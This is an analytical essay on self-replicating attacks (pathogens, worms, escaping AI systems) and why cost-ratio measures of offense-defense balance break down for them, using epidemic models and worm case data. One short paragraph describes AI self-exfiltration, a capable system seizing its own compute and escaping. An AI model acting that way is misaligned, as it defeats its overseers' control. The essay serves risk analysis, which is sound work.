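# Self-replicating attacks and the limits of cost-based measures of offense and defense

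## What a self-replicating attack is, and how offense and defense are usually compared

A self-replicating attack makes working copies of itself from resources it finds in its targets or surroundings, without further action by the attacker. Most weapons don't copy themselves. An air force that wants to destroy a second bridge needs a second bomb, which costs about as much as the first. Someone who creates a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, pays to write and release it, but each additional machine it infects costs them almost nothing. The *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) draws the same contrast for robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines: "A bomb is blown up only once – but one bot can become many".

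People who study security usually judge whether attackers or defenders have the advantage by comparing what each side must spend. An attacker's entry cost is what it pays to make and release the first working copy, and its marginal cost is what it pays to hit each additional target. The marginal cost of bombing stays high however many bombs an air force drops. A worm can have a large entry cost, because somebody has to find a way into widely used software, but its marginal cost is close to zero.

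The definition has three parts. First, the attack copies itself, and the copies can make more copies. A cluster bomb doesn't qualify because its bomblets can't produce others, so the harm is limited by the number packed at the factory. Second, the copying uses resources that the attack finds where it lands, such as the cells of an infected person or the processor and network connection of an infected computer. A missile factory also makes copies, but its owner pays for the resources. Third, the attack continues without the attacker. A computer worm can keep spreading while its author is in prison. A criminal gang can copy one piece of malicious software for free and use it against a thousand companies, but its members still have to pick each company and break in, so the break-ins stop when they stop working.

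### Four kinds of replicator

Pathogens are the oldest kind of self-replicating attack. A virus or bacterium multiplies inside a host and, if it is contagious, passes to the next one. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of a paper from the American research institute RAND, contrasts the speed of that process with the slowness of vaccines, which people must discover, test, approve, manufacture and distribute. An attack on people counts as self-replicating only if it is contagious. Anthrax multiplies in the body and kills, but it hardly ever passes from one person to another, so an attacker who wants more victims has to spread more spores.

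*Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, estimates that the 2017 computer worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused losses of about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively.

Self-replicating machines would build copies of themselves from the materials around them. Joy's microscopic robots are an imagined example. Nobody has yet used such a machine as a weapon.

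The newest kind is an AI system that installs itself on new hardware. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes a scenario that other writers call self-exfiltration, in which a very capable system gains unauthorised control of its own computing resources and escapes. A system that escaped to one new machine would be a replicator in the full sense only if the copy could also find and take over the next machine.

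### Where the offense-defense balance comes from

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend, with both sides doing their best. The idea comes from the study of war between states, where a successful attack meant defeating a country's army and taking its land.

Before scholars had much of a theory of offense and defense, delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 tried to limit or ban "offensive" weapons and failed, as Lynn-Jones recounts in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (2001). Most weapons are hard to classify as offensive or defensive, since a tank can hold a line as well as break one. Bridging equipment is a near-exception because it is useful mainly to an army crossing rivers inside enemy territory, an example Lynn-Jones credits to the political scientist George Quester.

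Modern offense-defense theory dates from Quester's book *Offense and Defense in the International System* (1977) and a 1978 article by Robert Jervis. An anthology from Harvard's Belfer Center includes both as the theory's foundations. According to Lynn-Jones, both men treated the balance between offense and defense as depending largely on the technology available at the time. Cannon, for example, made it easier to attack a castle, which had previously taken a long siege or an infantry assault across the moat.

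Jervis wanted to explain why states that only want to be left alone still arm against each other. When one state buys weapons to feel safer, its neighbors become less safe and buy weapons too. Scholars call this the security dilemma, and Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage and on whether states can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones.

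The first of these affects whether an arms race dies down or escalates. Suppose a rival adds $100 million of arms, and $0.50 of defense offsets each dollar of offense. The threatened state restores its safety with $50 million. The rival, now slightly less safe than before, responds with $25 million, and the additions keep shrinking toward zero. If offsetting each dollar instead takes $1.50, the state spends $150 million, the rival responds with $225 million, and the additions keep growing.

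The theory's other main prediction was that war is more likely when conquest is easy. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, listed ten ways this happens. For instance, even moderate states are tempted to expand, and negotiations fail more often because there is more to gain from cheating. His clearest example is a surprise attack that would turn a state's two-to-one inferiority in forces into a two-to-one superiority. The attack gains little if conquest requires a three-to-one advantage, but it can decide the war if one and a half to one is enough, and both sides know it. Van Evera added that belief in easy conquest brings the same dangers as the reality, and in his case studies the belief had the larger effects. The governments that went to war in 1914, for example, expected a short and decisive campaign, but the fighting was deadlocked for years.

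James Fearon, another political scientist, objected that easy conquest should make states more careful, because war then carries a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera conceded that the argument "seems deductively sound" but replied that very few leaders in history have reasoned that way. Lynn-Jones reports that several other critics tested whether the offense-defense balance explains how often wars occur and who wins battles, and concluded that it does not. At a conference in 2000, Dan Reiter proposed abandoning the theory.

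That dispute is about the causes of war. The relative difficulty of attack and defense can be a useful measure whether or not Van Evera was right about 1914. For example, it is useful to someone who wants to know whether a hospital network can withstand a cyberattack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, observe that writers now commonly apply the concept well beyond the seizure of territory, most often to conflict in cyberspace.

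### Competing definitions, and the cost ratio

Nearly everyone accepts "relative ease" as the informal meaning of the offense-defense balance, but they disagree about what determines it and how to measure it. The delegates of 1932 had looked for it in the weapons themselves. Jervis instead offered two measures. The first is how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on offense. The second is whether a state with given forces does better to strike first or to wait. In an earlier article, from 1995, Lynn-Jones defined the balance as the ratio of investments at which the attacker wins, and held that technology sets a single value for the whole world. Van Evera counted everything that makes conquest easier or harder, including geography, military doctrine, the social structure of states and their alliances. He proposed measuring the balance by the chance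 that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources, or by the resource advantage the aggressor would need for a given chance of success. Another school held that military skill and the way states use their forces matter most.

Each definition of the balance has a drawback. Defining it by technology alone gives a single number that nobody knows how to observe. Critics of Van Evera's broad version objected that it includes too many variables to measure, and that it comes close to circularity when used to predict that war is likelier where conquest is easy. If the balance includes skill, it changes with every pair of opponents and can no longer describe an era.

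Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), set Jervis's question about striking first aside as a separate subject and built their definition on cost. If the defender invests X in its forces, and the attacker must invest Y in order to take territory, the balance is

Y / X

This is the cost ratio. A larger number favors defense.

Lynn-Jones describes a thought experiment to show how the balance between offense and defense could be measured. The US Army gives a defending commander a fixed sum to spend on any weapons and troops at current prices, and gives an attacking commander larger and larger sums until the attacker wins reliably. "Reliably" could mean 70 percent of the time, 90 percent, or every time, as long as the standard stays the same from year to year.

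Here is such an exercise with invented numbers. The defender has $10 billion.

| Attacker's investment | Chance of taking the territory | Cost ratio at that investment |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | 1 |
| $20 billion | 40% | 2 |
| $30 billion | 70% | 3 |
| $40 billion | 90% | 4 |

If a 70 percent chance counts as success, Y is $30 billion and the balance is 3. If success requires a 90 percent chance, the balance is 4. Suppose a new weapon halves the attacker's costs. At the 70 percent standard, the balance drops to 1.5, which is a large shift toward offense, although the attacker still has to outspend the defender.

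The cost ratio measures how difficult an attack is but doesn't account for each side's wealth, so it can't predict who will win. At a ratio of 3, an attacker with $60 billion to spend can still take the territory because it can afford the extra cost of attacking.

Garfinkel and Dafoe put the same idea in more general terms. They write the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. Economists call a function of this type a contest success function. One then picks a level of success S* and looks for the smallest A at which F(A, D) = S*. That A is Glaser and Kaufmann's Y, with D as their X. (Garfinkel and Dafoe turn the fraction over and divide D by A, so that their number rises as attack gets easier.)

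Written this way, the formula shows that the ratio may depend on how much the defender spends. Lynn-Jones's 1995 version implied a constant ratio, so that if $3 million of offense just beats $1 million of defense, $6 million must just beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a wall along a border. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so a defender who pays for the whole length gets much more than twice the protection. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition allows for this because it takes the ratio at a particular level of defensive spending.

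### What the ratio takes for granted

Glaser and Kaufmann say that any measure of this sort requires settling several assumptions in advance. These assumptions are reasonable enough for armies, but most of them are harder to justify for self-replicating attacks.

X and Y are what the two sides pay for their forces, not counting the lives and equipment lost in the war. An attacker willing to accept heavier losses may succeed with a cheaper army, so two ratios are comparable only at the same level of losses.

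The comparison also has to specify how much territory the attacker wants. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with an invented country whose mountains make it costly to invade. Taking half of the country costs the attacker three times what the defense costs. But the defender has too few people to cover the whole territory, so the ratio falls to 1:1 if the attacker wants all of it.

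The measure depends on the final outcome of a war, not on who wins particular battles. For example, an army that captures a trench in the morning and loses it by night has won a battle but gained no territory.

Both sides must also play their best, because if a general wastes a good army, the result mostly reflects the general's mistakes rather than the balance between offense and defense. Lynn-Jones's exercise includes this condition by letting each commander choose whatever forces and tactics seem optimal.

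Finally, the ratio must be defined for a specific attacking state and defending state, not for the international system as a whole. Each pair of states therefore has two ratios, one for each possible attacker. In the forum essay, the first country must spend three times as much as its neighbor to invade it, while the neighbor could invade the first country for a sixth of what it would cost to stop the invasion.

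### What people mean by offense dominance

Offense dominance means that the balance favors the attacker. The obvious reading in terms of the cost ratio is a value below 1, where attacking costs less than defending. Van Evera rejected that reading for conquest because it is "almost never easier to conquer than to defend", so the term would describe almost nothing. He called offense dominant whenever conquest is fairly easy by the usual standard. The fall from 3 to 1.5 in the example above could count as offense dominance under his definition, but not under the stricter reading.

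Current writing on biology and AI uses the word even more loosely. According to the forum essay, people who work on biosecurity often describe their field as offense-dominant and hope new technology will make it defense-dominant. The RAND paper behind *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* finds that four of five asymmetries in biology favor the attacker. The low price of an attack is only one of these, and the paper lists it separately from how fast a pathogen spreads. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, calls genetic weapons offense-dominant because they vary so much, escape detection and are hard to trace to whoever released them.

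## How a replicating attack grows, what stops it, and what delay costs

The standard epidemiological model of how an infection spreads fits a computer worm about as well as a biological virus, because its only inputs are how quickly infected targets infect others and for how long.

W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick published the model in 1927. Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, call that paper the highlight of the field and complain that people remember only its simplest special case, the SIR model. The SIR model sorts targets into three groups. Susceptible targets can still catch the attack. Infectious targets have caught it and are passing it on. Removed targets have stopped passing it on because they have recovered, died, been repaired or been switched off.

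Let s be the susceptible fraction of all targets and i the infectious fraction. In the form that El Khalifi (2026), in *Dependence Structure and Epidemic Outcomes in Heterogeneous SIR Models*, uses, the two fractions change over time as follows:

ds/dt = −β s i

di/dt = β s i − γ i

The left-hand sides are the rates at which s and i change. β (beta) is the number of targets that one infectious target would infect per day if every target it reached were susceptible. The equations multiply s by i because a new infection occurs only when an infectious target reaches a susceptible one. γ (gamma) is the rate at which infectious targets stop being infectious, so a target stays infectious for an average of 1/γ, which is four days when γ is 0.25 per day.

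The reproduction number at the start, R0, is the average number of new targets that each infected target infects when there is no defense. In this model it is infections per day multiplied by the number of infectious days:

R0 = β / γ

### Early growth

At the beginning nearly every target is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the second equation shrinks to di/dt = (β − γ) i. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. The growth rate, r, and the doubling time, T, are

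r = β − γ = γ (R0 − 1)

T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.69 / r

If R0 is above 1, r is positive and the attack grows. If R0 is below 1, r is negative and the attack shrinks.

R0 and the doubling time are easy to confuse. An attack with an R0 of 2 whose targets stay infectious for 4.3 days doubles every three days, and so does one with an R0 of 3 whose targets stay infectious for 8.7 days. Nobody could tell the two apart from early case counts, but to stop the growth, defenders have to prevent half of the infections in the first attack and two-thirds in the second. As Diekmann and colleagues explain, you can't work out R0 from the observed growth unless you also know how soon after infection a target infects others.

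Suppose an attack starts with 10 infected targets, the number infected so far doubles every three days, and each infection costs the target's owner $1,000. After t days, the attack has infected 10 × 2^(t/3) targets.

| Day | Targets hit so far | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $10,000 |
| 15 | 320 | $320,000 |
| 30 | 10,240 | $10 million |
| 45 | 327,680 | $328 million |
| 60 | 10,485,760 | $10 billion |

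The second month does a thousand times as much harm as the first, and the attacker pays for neither. On any given day, half the harm so far happened in the last three days, so an attack of this kind can look minor until shortly before it becomes a disaster.

### What a late response costs

The response delay is the time from first release until a countermeasure takes effect. If the countermeasure stops all further spread, each extra doubling time of delay doubles the harm. Delaying the response by d more days multiplies the harm by 2^(d/T), where T is the doubling time in days. If the attack doubles every three days, for example, three more weeks of delay multiply the harm by 2^7, or 128.

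| Doubling time | One week later | Two weeks later | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | × 128 | × 16,384 | × 2.1 million |
| 3 days | × 5 | × 25 | × 128 |
| 7 days | × 2 | × 4 | × 8 |

In the three-day example, a response on day 39 limits the harm to about $82 million, while the same response on day 60 limits it to about $10 billion.

The multiplier depends only on how long the delay is, but the number of extra victims also depends on when it happens. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026) derives both results from the SIR model. A three-day delay adds 10 victims if it runs from day 0 to day 3, but more than five million if it runs from day 57 to day 60.

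*Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of the first COVID-19 wave in Spain, finds the same rule, that delaying the whole response by one doubling time doubles infections, hospitalizations and deaths. For England, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* estimates that confirmed cases would have been 74% lower if the measures had come one week earlier and 93% lower if they had come two weeks earlier, roughly a factor of four per week. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* models the same wave and gives smaller factors for deaths. A lockdown one week earlier would have reduced them by a factor of about 1.9, and one a week later would have increased them by a factor of about 2.7. All these figures come from rerunning a model in which early growth is already exponential, so they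 estimate how much delay mattered in one epidemic but can't serve as an independent test of the rule.

Delay can also make the defense itself more expensive. *Economic irreversibility in pandemic control processes* (2020) compares two societies that start and end with the same number of infected people. One holds R, the reproduction number under present conditions, at exactly 1 throughout. The other does little at first, lets infections grow, and then has to push R well below 1 to bring them back down. The second society spends less at first but more on average over the whole period, and it has more infections.

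Defenders must also wait to see whether a measure has worked. *Dynamics of COVID-19 under social distancing measures* simulated a perfect intervention, one that stops new infections at once. The number of mild cases still took about 2 days to peak, severe cases about 9 and critical cases about 15. With an intervention that was 70% effective, the lags grew to about 7, 17 and 30 days. If a measure fails and defenders judge it by critical cases alone, an attack that doubles every three days will grow 32-fold in the 15 days they take to find out.

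The doubling rule applies to the harm done before a decisive response, not to a long campaign of partial measures. *Optimizing infectious disease mitigation under dynamic conditions* (2025) simulated three years of an epidemic in which the authorities kept adjusting their control measures. In one case, a seven-day delay raised infections by 7.6% but the total cost, including that of the measures, by only 1.2%. Longer delays raised the total cost steadily, but never above the cost of doing nothing.

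### Saturation

Exponential growth can't last, because the attack uses up its targets. When a third of them are no longer susceptible, a third of the attempts that would have succeeded at the start now fail. The reproduction number under present conditions is therefore

R = R0 × s

When s falls to 1/R0, R is 1, so each infected target infects just one other on average. The number of infectious targets peaks at that point and then declines, but many new infections still follow because so many targets are infectious.

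The share of susceptible targets that the attack has hit by the end is the final size, z. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* has a short derivation of it that needs no calculus. Suppose there are N targets, where N is large. The attack hits zN of them in all, and each makes R0 attempts on average, so there are R0 × zN attempts. Spread evenly over N targets, that is R0 × z attempts per target. If the attempts land at random, the chance that a given target receives none is e^(−R0 z), where e is about 2.718. The targets that receive none are exactly the ones that escape, and they make up a share 1 − z. Hence

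z = 1 − e^(−R0 z)

Since z is on both sides, one solves the equation by starting with z = 1 and repeatedly putting the latest value into the right-hand side to get the next. For an R0 of 2, the successive values are 0.865, 0.823, 0.807 and 0.801, and they settle at 0.797.

| R0 | Share hit when the decline begins (1 − 1/R0) | Final size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
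| 3 | 67% | 94% |
| 5 | 80% | 99% |

An attack's final size rises steeply as R0 increases just above 1. If each infected target infects an average of 1.5 others, the attack eventually infects more than half of the targets it can reach. At an R0 of 2, three-eighths of all infections happen after the outbreak has begun to decline.

β and γ enter the equation only through R0, so two attacks with the same R0 reach the same final size even if one doubles every hour and the other every month. Speed affects the outcome only because a faster attack leaves less time to intervene.

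Saturation also limits how much harm delay can add. If the attack in the worked example has an R0 of 2 and one million reachable targets, it eventually hits about 800,000 of them and causes about $800 million in harm. The exponential formula has the attack passing one million targets on day 50, which is impossible. Once the attack has hit 400,000 targets, further delay can only roughly double the harm.

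The derivation assumes that a target's chance of infection stays the same throughout the outbreak. *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* points out that this assumption fails when people become more careful as cases rise. The equation then describes the outbreak that would have occurred if nobody had reacted.

### The containment threshold

Defenders can bring R down to 1 without waiting for the attack to use up its targets. If they protect a fraction v of the targets before the attack begins, only 1 − v remain susceptible, and R is R0 × (1 − v). It equals 1 when

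v = 1 − 1/R0

That level of protection is the containment threshold. *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* puts it at 29% to 44% of the population for an R0 between 1.4 and 1.8. The same formula gives the share of targets an unopposed attack has hit when it peaks and starts to decline. With an R0 of 2, defenders who protect half the targets in advance prevent the outbreak, but an unopposed attack peaks after hitting half the targets and goes on to hit another 30%.

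Real protection is imperfect, which raises the required coverage. If a vaccine or software patch stops only 80% of the infections it is meant to stop, defenders facing an R0 of 3 must cover 83% of targets instead of 67%. At an R0 above 5, even covering every target isn't enough.

Below the threshold the attack still does some harm, and one can add it up. Each infected target infects R others on average, those infect R² between them, and so on. When R is less than 1, the sum 1 + R + R² + … comes to 1/(1 − R), a result that Miller (2018), in *A primer on the use of probability generating functions*, derives for an outbreak that starts from one case. An attack that begins with n targets therefore hits, on average,

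n / (1 − R)

An attack that starts with 10 targets reaches a total of 20 if R is 0.5, 100 if R is 0.9, and 1,000 if R is 0.99. Above the threshold, at an R of 1.1 in a population of a million, the same start leads to about 176,000 targets if the attack takes off. If the harm is $1,000 per target, lowering R from 1.1 to 0.9 cuts the total harm from $176 million to $100,000.

Below the threshold, harm is proportional to what the attacker releases, as it is with bombs. An attacker who wants twice the damage has to start with twice as many infected targets.

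A countermeasure that lowers R but leaves it above 1 slows the attack without stopping it. For the attack with an R0 of 3 and 8.7 infectious days, halving R to 1.5 lengthens the doubling time from 3 days to 12. Defenders gain weeks to take other measures, but if they have none, the attack still hits 58% of its targets.

### Why many releases die out by chance

The equations above treat the number of infected targets as a smooth quantity, but when only three or four targets are infected, luck matters more than averages. The first carrier of a virus may stay at home, or the first machine infected with a worm may lose its connection, and the attack may end there. Miller calls it a common misconception that an epidemic is inevitable when R0 is above 1.

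The probability of dying out follows from a short argument. Let x be the chance that a chain of infections starting from one target dies out, and let p0, p1, p2 and so on be the chances that a target infects none, one, two or more others. If the first target infects two others, the chain dies only if both of their chains die, which has probability x². Adding up the possibilities gives

x = p0 + p1 x + p2 x² + p3 x³ + …

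The answer is the smallest x between 0 and 1 that satisfies the equation. When R0 is 1 or less, x = 1, meaning the outbreak is certain to stay small, unless every target infects exactly one other. *Indication of demographic and epidemiological data on early-stage risks* (2026) proves the same for populations made up of several groups.

In one of Miller's examples, two-thirds of those infected infect three others and the rest infect nobody, so R0 is 2. The equation becomes x = 1/3 + (2/3) x³, and x, the probability that the attack dies out, is 0.37. A third of the chains end with the first target, and later extinctions add less than four percentage points, so an attack that survives its first few generations will probably keep going.

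R0 alone doesn't determine the chance of extinction. All four attacks below have an R0 of 2.

| How infections vary between targets | Chance that one release dies out |
|---|---|
| Every target infects exactly two others | 0% |
| Infections land purely at random | 20% |
| A third infect nobody, two-thirds infect three | 37% |
| SIR model, where infectious time varies at random | 50% |

An attack is more likely to die out the more unevenly its targets spread it, because the first target probably infects nobody. Epidemiologists measure this unevenness with a number, k, which is small when a few carriers cause most of the spread. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* gives a 24% chance of survival for an R0 of 3 and a k of 0.16, values close to earlier estimates for the 2003 SARS virus. At that rate, about three out of four introductions die out. COVID-19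 may have spread even more unevenly. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* estimated that about 10% of cases caused 80% of the spread.

An attacker can make it less likely that the attack dies out by starting with more than one target. If each chain dies out with probability x and the chains are independent, all n chains die out with probability x^n. When each chain has a 24% chance of surviving, ten chains have only a 6% chance of all dying out. In *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures* (2026), a model of disease arriving from abroad, the number of people initially infected was likewise among the strongest influences on whether an outbreak followed.

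The attacks that survive are also larger than average. After g generations, the average number of newly infected targets is R0 to the power g, counting chains that have died out as zero. If three in four chains have died out, the survivors must average about four times that number. Miller warns that a response scaled to the overall average will be too big if the outbreak has died out and too small if it hasn't.

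### Uneven targets

The analysis so far assumes that all targets are alike. Real targets differ in how easily an attack infects them and in how widely they spread it. If only their susceptibility varies, the outbreak ends up smaller than the final-size equation predicts, because the most vulnerable targets are infected early and the remaining ones are harder to infect.

Often, though, the two go together. A person with many contacts is more likely both to catch a disease and to pass it on, and a busy server is exposed in the same two ways. El Khalifi gives the corrected reproduction number for this case:

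R0 = (β / γ) × E[C X]

X is a target's susceptibility and C is its infectivity, each scaled so that the average target scores 1. E[C X], the average of their product, is greater than 1 when the same targets score high on both.

In an invented example, a tenth of the targets are hubs, which are 11 times as likely as ordinary targets to catch the attack and 11 times as good at spreading it. Each infected hub infects 2.75 others on average, and each infected ordinary target infects 0.25. Because hubs catch the attack more easily, they make up more than half of the first targets infected. The reproduction number is therefore 1.6, and the attack grows. A simple average over all targets would be 0.5, which would make the attack look harmless.

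In a uniform population, an attack with an R0 of 1.6 would reach about two-thirds of all targets. Here it reaches about 69% of the hubs but only 10% of the other targets, or 16% overall. Defenders also do better if they know which targets are the hubs. Protecting all the hubs, which make up a tenth of the population, brings R down to about 0.1. Defenders who choose targets at random have to protect 38% of the population to bring R down to the threshold of 1.

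El Khalifi shows that no simple rule determines whether unevenness among targets makes an outbreak larger or smaller. When the more susceptible targets are also more infectious, a small increase in unevenness makes the outbreak larger for any R0 above 1. In every case, if a share of the targets is practically immune, the outbreak's final size can't exceed the remaining share.

The pattern of contacts affects the final size of an attack even when all the targets are alike. The SIR model assumes that any target can meet any other. *Dynamics of Multi-stage Infections on Networks* derives a different final-size formula for a network in which each target has a fixed number of contacts. Suppose that number is four, and an infected target passes the attack to each contact with a probability of two-thirds. Each newly infected target caught the attack from one of its contacts, which leaves three it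 can infect, so R0 is again 2. The network formula gives a final size of 98%, compared with 80% in the well-mixed model. Predicting the total harm therefore requires knowing something about how the targets connect, as well as an estimate of R0.

### Where growth is slower than exponential

An outbreak grows exponentially only if each newly infected target finds as many uninfected targets as the first one did. In a village where everybody's contacts know each other, it finds fewer, because many of its contacts are already infected. The same happens when an outbreak spreads over land, since the targets behind its edge are already infected. Diekmann and colleagues note that such outbreaks settle into a front that advances at a constant speed. On flat ground, the infected area then grows with the square of the time, which is much slower than exponential growth.

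Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, describe slower growth with one extra parameter. If C is the number of cases so far, its rate of increase is

dC/dt = r C^p

With p equal to 1, growth is exponential. With p equal to 0, the outbreak adds the same number of cases every day. Between the two lies growth that speeds up but takes longer and longer to double. (The advancing front on flat ground corresponds to a p of one half.)

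A small difference between p and 1 matters a great deal. The table changes only p, keeping the worked example's 10 initial targets and initial growth rate.

| p | Targets hit by day 30 | Targets hit by day 60 | Effect of responding on day 60 instead of day 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,240 | 10,485,760 | × 128 |
| 0.9 | about 1,900 | about 60,000 | × 10 |
| 0.6 | about 280 | about 1,100 | × 2.4 |

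Measured values vary widely. Chowell and Viboud report estimates above 0.85 for the 1918 influenza in San Francisco and a smallpox outbreak in Bangladesh, and about 0.4 for foot-and-mouth disease spreading between farms in Uruguay. For Ebola in West Africa, they report an average of about 0.6 across districts, with individual districts ranging from near 0.1 to nearly 1. They attribute slow growth to factors such as clustered contacts and changes in people's behavior. *GrowthPredict*, a guide to fitting such curves, mentions Ebola's need for close contact as a reason to expect slow growth.

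Nobody can be sure of p in the first weeks. Chowell and Viboud simulated 500 outbreaks with a p of 0.96, fitted an exponential curve to the first three generations of infection, and used it to forecast the next three. The forecasts diverged from the simulated outbreaks within a few generations. The $10 billion in the worked example depends on growth staying exponential for 20 doublings, and someone who has seen only the first five has little basis for assuming it will.

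Limited resources bend the curve as well. Copies compete for whatever they are made from, so growth slows as they approach the number that the surroundings can support. *Transmission dynamics and control of COVID-19 in Chile, March-October, 2020* uses a formula that puts both effects together:

dC/dt = r C^p (1 − C/K)

Growth stops when C reaches the ceiling, K. While C is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and has little effect. Small changes in p greatly change the estimate of K, so early data are a poor guide to how far an outbreak will spread.

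### In what sense the harm is unbounded

The harm from a self-replicating attack is finite, although people often describe it as unbounded. There are only so many people to infect and so many computers to take over. As Miller explains, a large outbreak would grow without limit in an infinite population, and in a real one only the size of the population limits it.

Write h for the harm per target, N for the number of reachable targets and n for the number infected at the start. If R stays below 1, the expected harm is

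h × n / (1 − R)

and if R0 is above 1, the attack takes off and nobody stops it, the harm is

h × z × N

Only the first formula includes n, which the attacker chooses. Above the threshold, the attacker's spending after the first release does not limit the harm. With an R0 of 2 and $1,000 of harm per compromised target, one release does about $800 million of harm among a million reachable targets and about $80 billion among a hundred million, and the attacker pays the same for both. The attack also doesn't take much longer to spread through the larger population. At a three-day doubling time, a hundredfold increase in the number of targets adds about 20 days.

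The equivalent formula for a bombing campaign is the harm per bomb multiplied by the budget and divided by the price of a bomb, and the number of bombs doesn't increase with the number of targets.

The attacker's money still matters before the release. A richer attacker may find a flaw in more widely used software, which raises N, or engineer a pathogen that spreads more easily, which raises R0. But this money is part of the entry cost and pays only for a better first copy.

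N isn't fixed either, because copies can change. Li and Knickerbocker, in *Functional Similarities between Computer Worms and Biological Pathogens*, give influenza as the model case. The virus keeps altering its protein structure, so people who had become immune are susceptible again. Some worms similarly encrypt each copy differently, so a scanner looking for known code doesn't recognize them. A worm's author can also send out new versions after the release, although this requires more work and spending. Each successful change returns protected or recovered targets to the susceptible group. An attack that defenders had brought below the threshold can then start growing again, and over time the total number of infections can exceed the number of targets, because the same target can be infected twice.

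Change can also weaken an attack. The attacker chooses h, R0 and the set of vulnerable targets only for the first copy. Among later copies, those that spread best become common, and doing more harm may not help them spread. A pathogen that kills quickly has less time to reach the next host. Li and Knickerbocker observe that an author can doom a worm by making it too aggressive, because detectors look for fast, noisy spreading. One worm they discuss, CodeRedII, stayed dormant for 24 hours in each machine before it began searching for others. *Superspreading and the evolution of virulence* models how a pathogen's harm to its host evolves. When a host's ability to transmit is unrelated to its other traits, superspreading doesn't alter the level of harm at which evolution settles, but it changes how fast the pathogen gets there and can make the path more variable.

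## Why the cost ratio fails when the attack copies itself

The cost ratio is the investment an attacker needs divided by the defender's investment. It works for armies because taking more territory takes more soldiers. It fails in five ways when an attack replicates itself. Scholars have described parts of three of them, usually when writing about conquest or ordinary hacking: ambitious attacks cost more, conquerors live off what they conquer, and one defender's safety depends on its neighbors. The other two concern when to stop counting the harm and what happens to the ratio at the containment threshold. They follow from the arithmetic of growth, and scholars of offense and defense have had little reason to work them out.

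### The ratio depends on when the counting stops

Take the attack that starts with 10 targets, doubles every three days and does $1,000 of harm per target. Suppose the attacker paid $1 million to build and release it, and defenders pay $100 to clean up each infected target.

| Day | Targets hit so far | Attacker's cost per dollar of harm | Attacker's cost divided by clean-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|
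| 0 | 10 | $100 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 320 | $3.13 | 31 |
| 30 | 10,240 | 10 cents | 1 |
| 45 | 327,680 | 0.3 cents | 0.03 |
| 60 | 10,485,760 | 0.01 cents | 0.001 |

After two weeks the attacker seems to have wasted a million dollars. By day 30 the two sides have spent about the same, and by day 60 the defenders have spent a thousand times as much as the attacker. Judged by cost, defense would have a large advantage on day 15 and offense would have one on day 60, even though neither side's technology or skill changed.

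The cost ratio works for bombs because it doesn't change with the number used. If each bomb costs $1 million and does $5 million of harm, a dollar of harm costs the attacker 20 cents, whether the attacker uses one bomb or a hundred.

If the ratio is computed after the outbreak ends, it mostly measures how many vulnerable targets there were. With an R0 of 2 and a million reachable targets, the attack hits about 800,000 of them, and the ratio in the last column ends at about 0.01. With a hundred million reachable targets, it ends at about 0.0001, even though the attacker did the same work. If the copies keep changing and reinfect targets that had recovered, the outbreak may never end, so there may be no final ratio to compute.

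Attacks that reach many victims are hard to count even when they don't copy themselves. Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, describes how attackers spread one investment in technology and skills over many attacks. He asks how to classify the Russian intrusion into SolarWinds, a company whose software updates carried the intruders' code to its customers. It could count as one campaign, an active intrusion into 110 organizations, or a dormant intrusion into 18,000. If the operation cost $18 million (an invented figure), the cost per attack would be $18 million, about $164,000, or $1,000, depending on the count used.

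### Reach costs nothing, and restraint may cost extra

Glaser and Kaufmann say that analysts have to fix the attacker's goal before measuring the offense-defense balance, because more ambitious attacks usually cost more. Their rule doesn't carry over to a replicating attack with R above 1, because the attacker pays only the entry cost whether the attack hits a thousand targets or a million.

GovAI gives figures for several worms, taking the effort behind the first three from Calleja and colleagues (2018).

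| Worm | Year | Effort to create it | Machines infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | 2 person-weeks | about 50 million |
| Sasser | 2004 | 2 person-months | 500,000 to 1 million |
| MyDoom | 2004 | 8 person-months | about 500,000 |
| WannaCry | 2017 | at least 1 person-year | about 230,000 |

The worm that took the least effort to create reached the most machines, so the extra effort behind later worms did not bring more victims. This doesn't show that effort reduces reach, because security improved a great deal between 2000 and 2017, and later authors had to work harder to get in at all.

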